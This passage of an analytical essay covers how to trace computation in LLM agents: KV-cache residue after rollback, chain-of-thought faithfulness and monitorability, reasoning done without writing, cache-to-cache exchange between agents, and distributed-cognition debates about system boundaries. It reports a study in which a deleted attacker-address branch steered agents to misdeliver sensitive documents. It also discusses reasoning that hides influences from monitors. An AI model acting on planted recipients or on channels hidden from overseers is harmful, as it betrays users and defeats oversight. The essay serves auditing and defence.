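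The number of layers also limits how many steps a model can perform in sequence before it writes a token. In a standard model, activations carry information up from layer to layer, and that information can return to the bottom layer only through a token the model writes. A model with 60 layers that answers immediately can perform at most 60 layers' worth of steps in sequence. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, the limit rises to 60,060. Long step-by-step work therefore has to pass through the text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) use this fact to distinguish tasks that require a model to write out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to do so.

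A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. For each token, a 60-layer model with eight sets of keys and values per layer, where each key or value is 128 numbers long at two bytes a number, caches 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or nearly two million bits. The server can usually discard this cache safely because it can recompute it from the text.

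### A deleted branch that still chose the recipient

Recomputing the cache from the transcript reproduces the cache the model used only if the server built that cache from the same transcript. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested what happens when the server did not build the cache from the transcript.

An agent has to choose a recipient for a sensitive document and deliver it. The task authorises only the finance desk, but while exploring, the agent finds material that names an attacker's address instead. The application rejects this branch and deletes it from the transcript but keeps the session's cache, as some applications do to save time. It then instructs the agent to choose a recipient and deliver the document.

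Zhang and Yang tested each of seven open-weight models on every combination of three sources for the rejected material (a retrieved document, a tool result or a user's message) and three wordings, which ranged from a bare statement of the recipient to a command. This gave 63 cases. The models always output the most likely token, so each case had one fixed outcome.

| Condition | What the model had to work from | Deliveries to the attacker |
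|---|---|---|
| Leftover cache | A cache that includes the rejected branch, plus the final instruction | 25 of 63 |
| Rebuilt cache | A cache made from the approved transcript, plus the same instruction | 0 of 63 |
| Full restart | The approved transcript and instruction, processed afresh | 0 of 63 |
| Branch restored to the text | The same, with the rejected material included | 25 of 63 |

The new text is identical, token for token, in the first two conditions, so the difference must come from the cache. The leftover cache was also longer than the rebuilt one, and length alone might have had an effect. To check, Zhang and Yang replaced the attacker's address with neutral tokens without changing the cache's length, and none of the 25 harmful deliveries remained.

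A leftover command redirected the document in 10 of 21 cases, and a bare statement was enough to redirect it in 7 of 21. Zhang and Yang repeated the test on five of the models using the rollback function in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. They confirmed that the function had removed the branch from the saved transcript, but 25 of 45 deliveries still went to the attacker. In the original set-up, a prompt telling the model to distrust rejected content cut the number of deliveries to the attacker to 14. Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to its approved length, or restoring an earlier snapshot of it stopped the problem in every case they tried.

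Two small models, Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B, each failed all nine of their cases and account for 18 of the 25 failures in 63 cases. Three of the seven models never failed, so 25 in 63 is not the rate at which agents in general make this mistake. The fault also requires a session that keeps its cache after the application deletes something. Serving software such as vLLM is not exposed because it reuses cached results only for tokens in the new request. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown, and Shah and Kathrotia note that an outside auditor can't check a rollback directly when the provider hides the cache.

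This is still a problem for anyone who relies on ordinary logs. A log of the approved transcript would mention the finance desk but not the attacker, so an investigator would probably blame the model for inventing an address. The result also violates the independence condition, under which earlier events can affect a call only through its recorded input.

This result is weaker evidence for mysterious inner computation. In all 63 cases, the leftover cache had the same effect that the deleted words would have had if they had remained visible. The information passed through a medium that the application's developers had not listed. Shah and Kathrotia propose tying each action and rollback to the identifier of the cache behind it, or recording that the server does not expose one.

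### Written reasoning that carries the work

If a model uses the reasoning it writes before it answers to reach that answer, the text records many intermediate states that an investigator would otherwise be missing. But a model can also reach an answer one way and describe a different way in its written reasoning.

An investigator can test whether a model relies on the text it writes by editing that text. If a model writes a running total after each refund, the investigator can raise one of those totals by $10 and see whether the final answer rises too. If it does, the model was using the written number. If the answer is still correct, the model either noticed the change and corrected it or was getting the sum from somewhere else. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut models' reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it. They found that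 the answers depended heavily on the text for some tasks and very little for others.

In other experiments, a researcher changes the question by adding a hint that points to a particular answer, then compares the result with an unhinted run. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it, and the written reasoning should mention that influence. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses several tests of this kind, with hints in hard science questions and instructions that reward deliberate mistakes. A second model, acting as a monitor, reads the reasoning without the final answer and predicts a property of the first model's behaviour. In another test, the monitor must name the theorems that the first model applied.

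*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, and one that always raises the alarm scores zero. The score measures how useful the model's written reasoning is for prediction. It doesn't show whether the computation ran through that reasoning, since a model might write an accurate account after the computation is done.

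A model's written reasoning can include real steps of its computation but omit what influenced them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) treats the necessity of chain of thought as a matter of degree and separates the steps a model took from what influenced it. For example, a model might need to write out the sums to add the refunds, so that every written sum is a real step, but write nothing about why it chose the tax column.

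Investigators often do not have the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, OpenAI gives its customers summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary, but by default it returns neither for its Fable and Mythos models. A summary is another model-written paraphrase, with the same risks as the summaries that scaffolds write during compaction.

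### How much models can do without writing

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. It reports that earlier models in the tests had managed problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most.

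OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity in the base model, before any further training, went with better reasoning without written steps. Since pretraining consists largely of pushing perplexity down, the hidden share of the work seems likely to grow as a by-product of ordinary progress. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, goes further and argues that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to this ability. The evidence in the post is a strong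 correlation, and models with lower perplexity tend to be better in other ways too. For predicting how much future logs will show, though, the correlation may be enough.

Some design changes raise the limit set by the number of layers. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes each token, so 60 layers with four loops allow 240 layers' worth of steps, and eight loops allow 480. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared Ouro models at different numbers of loops and found that, on most tasks, they wrote about as much text with eight loops as with four. The length of the written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how much computation the model did. draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, which would fit the model's result on the mathematics problems.

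OpenAI's researchers found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains when asked. They call this ability an imperfect proxy for how easy a model is to monitor. An investigator should still give less weight to reasoning from a model that can leave things out on request.

The record still shows what goes into a call and what comes out, but not the detail in between. A scaffold can recover some of that detail by making the model work in smaller steps. If the model has to add up the refunds with a script, anyone can rerun the addition, even if the model could have added them correctly itself.

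### Agents that exchange internal states

Agents usually communicate in text, which an investigator can read, but they don't have to. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a small trained network that converts one model's KV cache into a form another model can use. The second model receives the first one's processed version of a text without the first writing anything. In the paper's tests, this was somewhat more accurate than exchanging text and roughly twice as fast. Since a token can carry so little information, there is a clear incentive to bypass text.

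An agent can also pass internal states to its own later calls. KVMEM, a system by Chai and colleagues, does this by saving older parts of the cache. It loads the saved states from memory or disk and adjusts them to their new positions, so the model doesn't have to process the text again, as it would with ordinary retrieval. This lets a laptop with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory handle a history of a million tokens, four times what the model can read at once.

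A cached block can contain information that is not in its own text, which complicates tracing. The model computed the block's keys and values while it could also read whatever came earlier. Suppose an old message says "use the same rate as before", and the rate, 0.15, appears in an earlier block that KVMEM does not bring back. The cached version of the message may still carry information about the 0.15, although the number is nowhere in its text. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026), which Zhang and Yang cite, demonstrates a related effect in which correcting a piece of the source text can fail to change the model's behaviour, because the original version has already influenced the cached states of later text.

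So a list of the blocks that entered a call is no longer a complete record of the input. A better record would also identify the cache and the text that was in the sending model's context when it produced the cache. An investigator can then run the same kind of test as with the discount file, by giving the sending model a rate of 0.20 instead of 0.15, passing on the new cache and checking whether the receiving model's price changes. Zhang and Yang point to an audit by Cheng and colleagues that uses such controlled changes to examine caches passed between agents.

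Such a test can establish that the receiver's answer depends on the rate, but it can't produce a readable message, because none existed. Everyone on the ship's telephone circuit understands what the bearing "zero six zero" means, but nobody agreed on a meaning for the numbers in a cache. The investigator has to experiment to work out what each exchange conveyed, one question at a time, and will miss anything they didn't think to vary.

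### Following an item through the network

Interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, offers a way to trace information inside a single call. Its basic experiment, activation patching, resembles changing one copy of the discount rate. The investigator runs the call twice, once with a printed price of 85 in the context (run A) and once with 80 (run B). They then repeat run A but replace the activations at one position and layer with those from run B. Treat each price as a single token, and let *m* be log P(85) − log P(80) at the point where the model writes the price. The share of the difference that passes through the replaced activations is roughly

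(*m*_A − *m*_patched) / (*m*_A − *m*_B).

A result near 1 means that the replacement was enough to switch the email from 85 to 80. In the early layers, this should happen only at the position of the printed price. If in later layers it happens only at the end of the text, where the model is about to write, the price has moved from one position to the other in between, along a path whose media are positions and layers.

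Like other interventions, patching can trigger backup routes. Mixing two runs can also put the network in a state that no real input would produce. A successful patch locates the difference between 85 and 80 but does not show what else the same activations represent.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a way to partly read a model's internal states. Researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with an approximation made of units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers substituted features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model never wrote down the intermediate result, Texas, so a trace recorded outside the model would have missed it.

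When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Its explanation is a clear example of text that accompanies a computation but doesn't record it.

The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. An agent's call may contain 100,000 tokens, and a run may contain hundreds of calls. Nobody is going to examine the computation inside every call, but the outside trace can indicate which call to examine. In the failed run where the agent counted films in two rankings, that call would be the comparison at step 16.

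## What a traced path shows about where the computing system ends

A trace inwards ends at the network's layers, but a trace outwards has no natural end. Suppose the shop's agent has to quote a price to a customer abroad. It reads in `notes.md`, which only the agent edits, that this customer pays in euros. It asks the shopkeeper, who confirms that the customer gets the members' price of $85. A sub-agent finds the item's weight in the catalogue, and a courier's online service uses the weight to calculate a delivery charge of $15. A public web page gives an exchange rate of 0.90 euros to the dollar. The agent runs a script that multiplies the $100 total by 0.90, and it quotes €90.

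An investigator with good records could trace each of these numbers to its source and might still not know which sources belong to the system that computed the price.

### Functional relations and the regress

Hollan and colleagues decide what belongs to a process by how elements work together rather than where they are, so its membership can change from moment to moment. In an example Blomberg gives from Hutchins's book, the working system includes the compass scale and the hairline while the bearing taker lines up the sight, and it changes when the task changes.

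By this rule, the courier's computer is part of the pricing process while it turns a weight into a charge, even if it is in another country, but unopened files on the shop's own disk are not. The rule also reconciles two descriptions in the review by Zhou and colleagues, which calls the harness the agent's cognitive environment but also describes the agent's intelligence as distributed across the harness's parts. A memory store can be part of the process when it is used to recall the customer's currency, and part of the environment when a script does the multiplication.

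But the rule doesn't limit how far back to go. The exchange rate on the web page may have come from a bank, which calculated it from thousands of trades. The model could write the script because its training text included many people's explanations of how to convert currencies, and engineers built the tool that ran it. Hollan and colleagues somewhat encourage tracing further back, since they describe culture as a process that accumulates partial solutions to common problems. Every link is real, so the path itself gives no reason to stop at one rather than the next.

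Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, uses "cognitive bloat" to describe the danger of counting too much as part of a system. The philosopher Robert Rupert raised a similar objection to extended cognition, the view that a person's thinking sometimes includes things outside the body. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he says that one could count any two things as a single system if their relation matters to understanding one of them. The result might be very many short-lived systems, or perhaps just one, because everything is related to everything else in some way.

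The choice of where to draw the system's boundary has practical consequences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear once a harness surrounds it. In one of its examples, explicit steps for reasoning and checking turned failed cooperation in the card game Hanabi into reasonable play. Trott gives the example of someone who wants to build a mathematics tutor and has to know whether the reliable answers came from a language model alone or from one with a calculator.

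### Four rules for where to stop

The table applies four possible rules to the sources behind the €90. A source is part of the computing system under the first rule if this answer used it, under the second if the scaffold controls it, under the third if the agent can rewrite it, and under the fourth if it lasts from one step to the next.

| Source | Used in this answer | Under the scaffold's control | Open to rewriting by the agent | Lasts across steps |
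|---|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.md` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public web page | Yes | No | No | Yes, but it may change |
| Courier's remote service | Yes | Only the request | No | Yes |
| Sub-agent | Yes | Yes | Partly, through its instructions | Not usually after it replies |
| Shopkeeper | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only the file meets every criterion. Including whatever the answer used is close to Trott's suggestion, which is to count the language model, the calls it made to other software and at least the web pages it accessed in a given operation. This leaves out most of the internet. The words "in a given operation" set the limit, because they exclude everything that happened before the customer's request arrived. This convention is sensible, but the investigator chooses it. It also defines a new system for every question, so nobody can use it to judge whether the shop's agent is better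 than it was last week.

Defining the system as whatever the scaffold controls fits the way people assign responsibility for repairs. This rule puts the sub-agent inside and the shopkeeper outside, because the shopkeeper can stop the scaffold but not the reverse. The courier's service is harder to place, since the scaffold decides when to call it but not how it works. The same is true of the language model if the shop rents it over the internet, so the rule, applied strictly, would put the model outside its own agent.

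Whether an agent can rewrite something is a better test of which information can go out of date without the agent's involvement than of where the computing system ends. A file that only the agent can change will stay as the agent left it, while a public page may not. Drawing the boundary around what the agent can rewrite would put a private copy of that page inside the system. But it would also include any public wiki the agent can edit, and exclude the model, because an agent doesn't normally change its model's weights during a run.

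Persistence has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the process that multiplied 100 by 0.90, which ended as soon as it printed the answer. Rupert applies the idea more successfully to research on how children learn to walk. The psychologists want to explain a skill that stays with the child and that the child can use on floors that played no part in the learning. The floors are replaceable, so they are not part of the system that has the skill.

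*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) draws much the same boundary for software, keeping an agent's code, prompts and starting tools fixed while the environment changes. This seems the best boundary for comparing the competence of two agents, because it stays the same from run to run. It is a poor one for explaining the €90, because it leaves out the exchange rate. It also leaves unclear whether `notes.md` falls inside the boundary, since the agent made that file after the developers had finished.

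### Whether a measurement can find the boundary

Hutchins proposed a more ambitious rule, which places boundaries where the density of interaction among media drops steeply. In an agent, the steepest drop is probably at the edge of the model, because the tokens that leave it carry much less information than its internal states. The rule therefore seems to pick out the model rather than the whole agent. The script's process would be a second dense region, connected to the model by a line of printed output. If two models exchanged their internal states directly, the rule might count them as one system.

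Blomberg found a similar problem on the ship. The telephone circuit is a narrow, well-defined channel that connects two parts of the crew, the bearing takers and the bridge. The density of interaction therefore gives no special reason to treat the whole crew as one unit.

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, propose speed of access instead. They suggest that an outside store can be part of an agent's working memory if using it takes very little time compared with a step of reasoning. Let *r* be the time for one step, *c* the time for one lookup and *β* the largest share of the total time that memory may take. The number of lookups the agent can afford per step is

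*f* = (*β* / (1 − *β*)) × (*r* / *c*).

If *β* is 0.1 and each step lasts one second, the agent can make about 953 lookups per step in a store within its own process. It can make only 0.36 lookups per step in a database reached over the internet, so it can't consult that database at every step.

A test of the effect used a guard that checked the store before each action to prevent repeats. The guard had a fixed amount of time for memory lookups. When the store was in the same process, the agent repeated none of 12 actions. When each lookup took an extra 110 milliseconds, it repeated 7.2 on average. But at that delay the guard didn't have time for a single lookup, so the result mainly shows that an agent repeats itself when it can't check what it has done.

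Khan and Lipizzi recognise that speed alone doesn't make a store working memory. In another test, agents saved up to 17 items in a fast store but read from it only once per run, and Khan and Lipizzi don't claim that this store was working memory. They also accept that whether a store counts depends on the speed of the thinker, so a database could be working memory for a slow enough model. They concede to Adams and Aizawa that no measure of speed or reliability can show that a store is part of a cognitive process instead of merely supplying it, and claim only that a fast store does the same job.

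### How far Rupert's argument reaches

The best-known example Rupert criticizes comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes facts in a notebook and uses it to look up a museum's address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, because he always has the notebook at hand, can use it easily and trusts it immediately.

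Rupert replies that a telephone directory service passes the same tests. Otto can always ring it and believes whatever the operator says, but it would be absurd to conclude that he already has a true belief about every listed number. Similarly, always trusting the exchange-rate page doesn't mean an agent knows the rate for every currency on it.

Clark and Chalmers also consider requiring that Otto consciously accepted the information earlier. Rupert points out that this gives a special role to an event inside Otto, which makes the notebook look more like a tool. William Lycan suggested requiring instead that Otto be responsible for creating the record. That would include `notes.md` and exclude the web page. But Rupert replies that a single keystroke can create an enormous database. An agent could download 10,000 pages into its own folder with one command, without any model call ever processing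 them.

Rupert prefers to say that thinking depends heavily on outside resources but doesn't include them. One can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but the economy was not part of the invasion. Memory experiments support this distinction. People who have learned that John is married to Sally are slower to learn that he is now married to Mary, because the old pair interferes with the new one. Writing both pairs in a notebook doesn't cause this interference. People also remember a pair of words better if they made up a sentence to connect them, whereas a notebook entry is just as easy to read whoever wrote it.

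Agents show a similar contrast. A file returns the same bytes however old it is, while an instruction 100,000 tokens back in the context had only a weak effect on one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. This is a good reason to treat files and context windows as different kinds of memory. Tracing has to keep them apart anyway, so the difference is not an objection to it.

Researchers can measure how much a system depends on its surroundings without moving the boundary between them. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that learn by trial and error to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. It counts a program as having externalised memory if the program would need more internal capacity to do as well without certain features of the environment. A program that could see the shortest path and had 16 adjustable numbers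 per action earned more reward than one that had 64 but could not see the path. The researchers had drawn this path in advance, so it was more like a signpost than a memory. In another experiment, the program created the path as it explored, which is closer to leaving itself a trail.

Rupert's 2004 paper is explicitly limited to individual subjects, which excludes what Hutchins calls socially distributed cognition, so it does not refute Hutchins's account of the ship. Rupert allows that a group may act as a computational system "of a sort" and leaves open whether it has mental states. In one footnote, he doubts that a company has beliefs just because its members can look things up. In another, he objects to Hutchins's proposal to treat larger systems as the standard case of cognition, arguing that when a person speaks a sentence, the person produces it.

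The argument therefore applies more directly to a single model with a notes file, which resembles Otto, than to a group of models that send each other messages. Rupert's *Against Group Cognitive States* asks whether a group such as Microsoft can literally intend to develop an operating system. Blomberg reports another of Rupert's arguments, that a group mind would need mental representations of its own. Charts and spoken numbers have conventional meanings that prompt thoughts in individual people, but on several leading theories that isn't enough to make them mental representations belonging to the group.

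### What the word "cognitive" adds

Blomberg accepts that the ship's crew and its tools compute, and asks why cognitive science should study them as a unit. Showing that one sailor's thinking includes a compass scale would not be enough, since that would extend the sailor's mind without giving the crew one. Blomberg concludes that the case for the larger unit depends on the crew having a form of agency, so that the crew itself can have goals and remember things. If it does, the system's computations are plausibly the crew's cognitive processes.

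It is hard to establish that the crew as a whole is an agent, because what its members do and how they communicate seem to explain its behaviour. The plotter knows where the ship is, and there may be no need to say that the crew knows it too. Blomberg tentatively suggests looking for representations that play a part in the system's computations but that no member has as a thought. Software makes this condition too easy to meet. The total in an accounting program's memory may be in nobody's thoughts, but that gives little reason to call the program and its users an agent in Blomberg's sense. The fact that AI researchers call their systems agents doesn't help either, because they usually use the word for something much less demanding.

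Graham Button of the Xerox Research Centre raised a more radical objection in a 1997 review of *Cognition in the Wild*. Button praises the description of navigation but notes that the book also urges cognitive science to expand into social life. Button argues that the account of the navigators' work would be no less convincing without any of the cognitive theory. Sociologists already have explanations of how people coordinate a division of labour. Button also thinks that modelling the mind as a computer was a mistake, and that applying the same model to a crew extends it.

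Part of this objection is weaker when applied to agents. Button complains that Hutchins's computational terms come from cognitive science and not from the sailors' own work. But people who build scaffolds talk about state, memory and messages, and a scaffold is literally a computer program. The complaint that the word "cognitive" explains nothing becomes harder to answer. Explaining the €90 requires stating what each number stood for and what happened to it, and calling the whole arrangement a cognitive system would not help anyone find a wrong exchange rate.

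### Hutchins's later revisions

Hutchins later acknowledged a different omission from the one Button had in mind. He writes in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that the book contains almost nothing about the navigators as flesh-and-blood people, and that the approach had remained "oddly disembodied".

The same paper returns to the ship to show what this left out. Before each fix, the navigators have to choose three landmarks whose lines will cross at good angles. They may look at the chart and imagine the lines, move a finger through the air about half a metre above it, or trace the lines on its surface. Sometimes they lay the plotting tool roughly in place and shift it about. They draw lines in pencil only later. An investigator with only the bearing log and the finished chart would miss most of the reasoning behind the choice of landmarks. In this respect, Hutchins's book had drawn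 the system's boundary too narrowly, although critics had complained of the opposite.

An agent's log has a similar gap wherever a person takes part. It records the shopkeeper's "yes", but not whether the shopkeeper checked a list of members, recognised the customer's name or guessed.

*The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013) extends the analysis further, from the single crew to the network of practices that makes such groups possible. In a queue, for example, people's positions record the order in which they arrived, so nobody has to remember it. This depends on a shared habit of seeing a line of bodies as a sequence, and often on ropes or signs that show where to stand. A trace of one customer's turn at the counter would show the queue in use but not how people acquired the practice.

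Blomberg notes that in *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins had argued that words such as "remembering" apply literally to the larger system. By 2013 the approach had become a way of looking at cognition, which no experiment could disprove. The boundaries of the system depend on the scale the investigator chooses, but within that scale the investigator must still find them by observation. Hutchins still looks for them by comparing how densely information flows.

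This is easier to defend than the earlier position, but the point about stopping rules still holds, because an investigator who chooses the scale can't use the perspective to show that the choice was correct. For example, the web page is a source at the scale of one price quotation, but the shop's agent is one of the page's many readers at the scale of the currency market.

### Explaining an answer without a group mind

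Tracing does not depend on the disputed claims. Blomberg concedes that researchers can follow representations through a particular workplace to understand it, and what information technology might do there, without facing these difficulties. The doubts concern distributed cognition as a theory of the human mind. Trott likewise says that describing a ship's crew as a cognitive system does not imply that the crew is conscious.

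Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, argue that groups can have specific capacities such as memory and problem solving, and try to show this without first settling what makes a process cognitive. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* replies that a group solves a problem if several agents bring about the result together. No further agent is required, even if no member could have solved the problem alone. This reply seems sufficient for the navigation team and for the €90. A trace can show that several parts produced an answer together, but the trace would look the same whether or not they formed a mind.

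The investigator still has to choose where to stop, and the question being investigated usually helps. If the question is why the agent quoted €90 and not €95, the trace can stop at the exchange rate on the page, since a rate of 0.95 would have given the other figure. If the quotation was wrong because the page showed last week's rate, the shop has a reason to trace further, to the page's publisher and how often it updates the rate. The model's training text contributed to both quotations but doesn't explain the difference between them. If the rate was correct but the shopkeeper had confused two customers, the error came from the shopkeeper, and nobody needs to investigate the web page.
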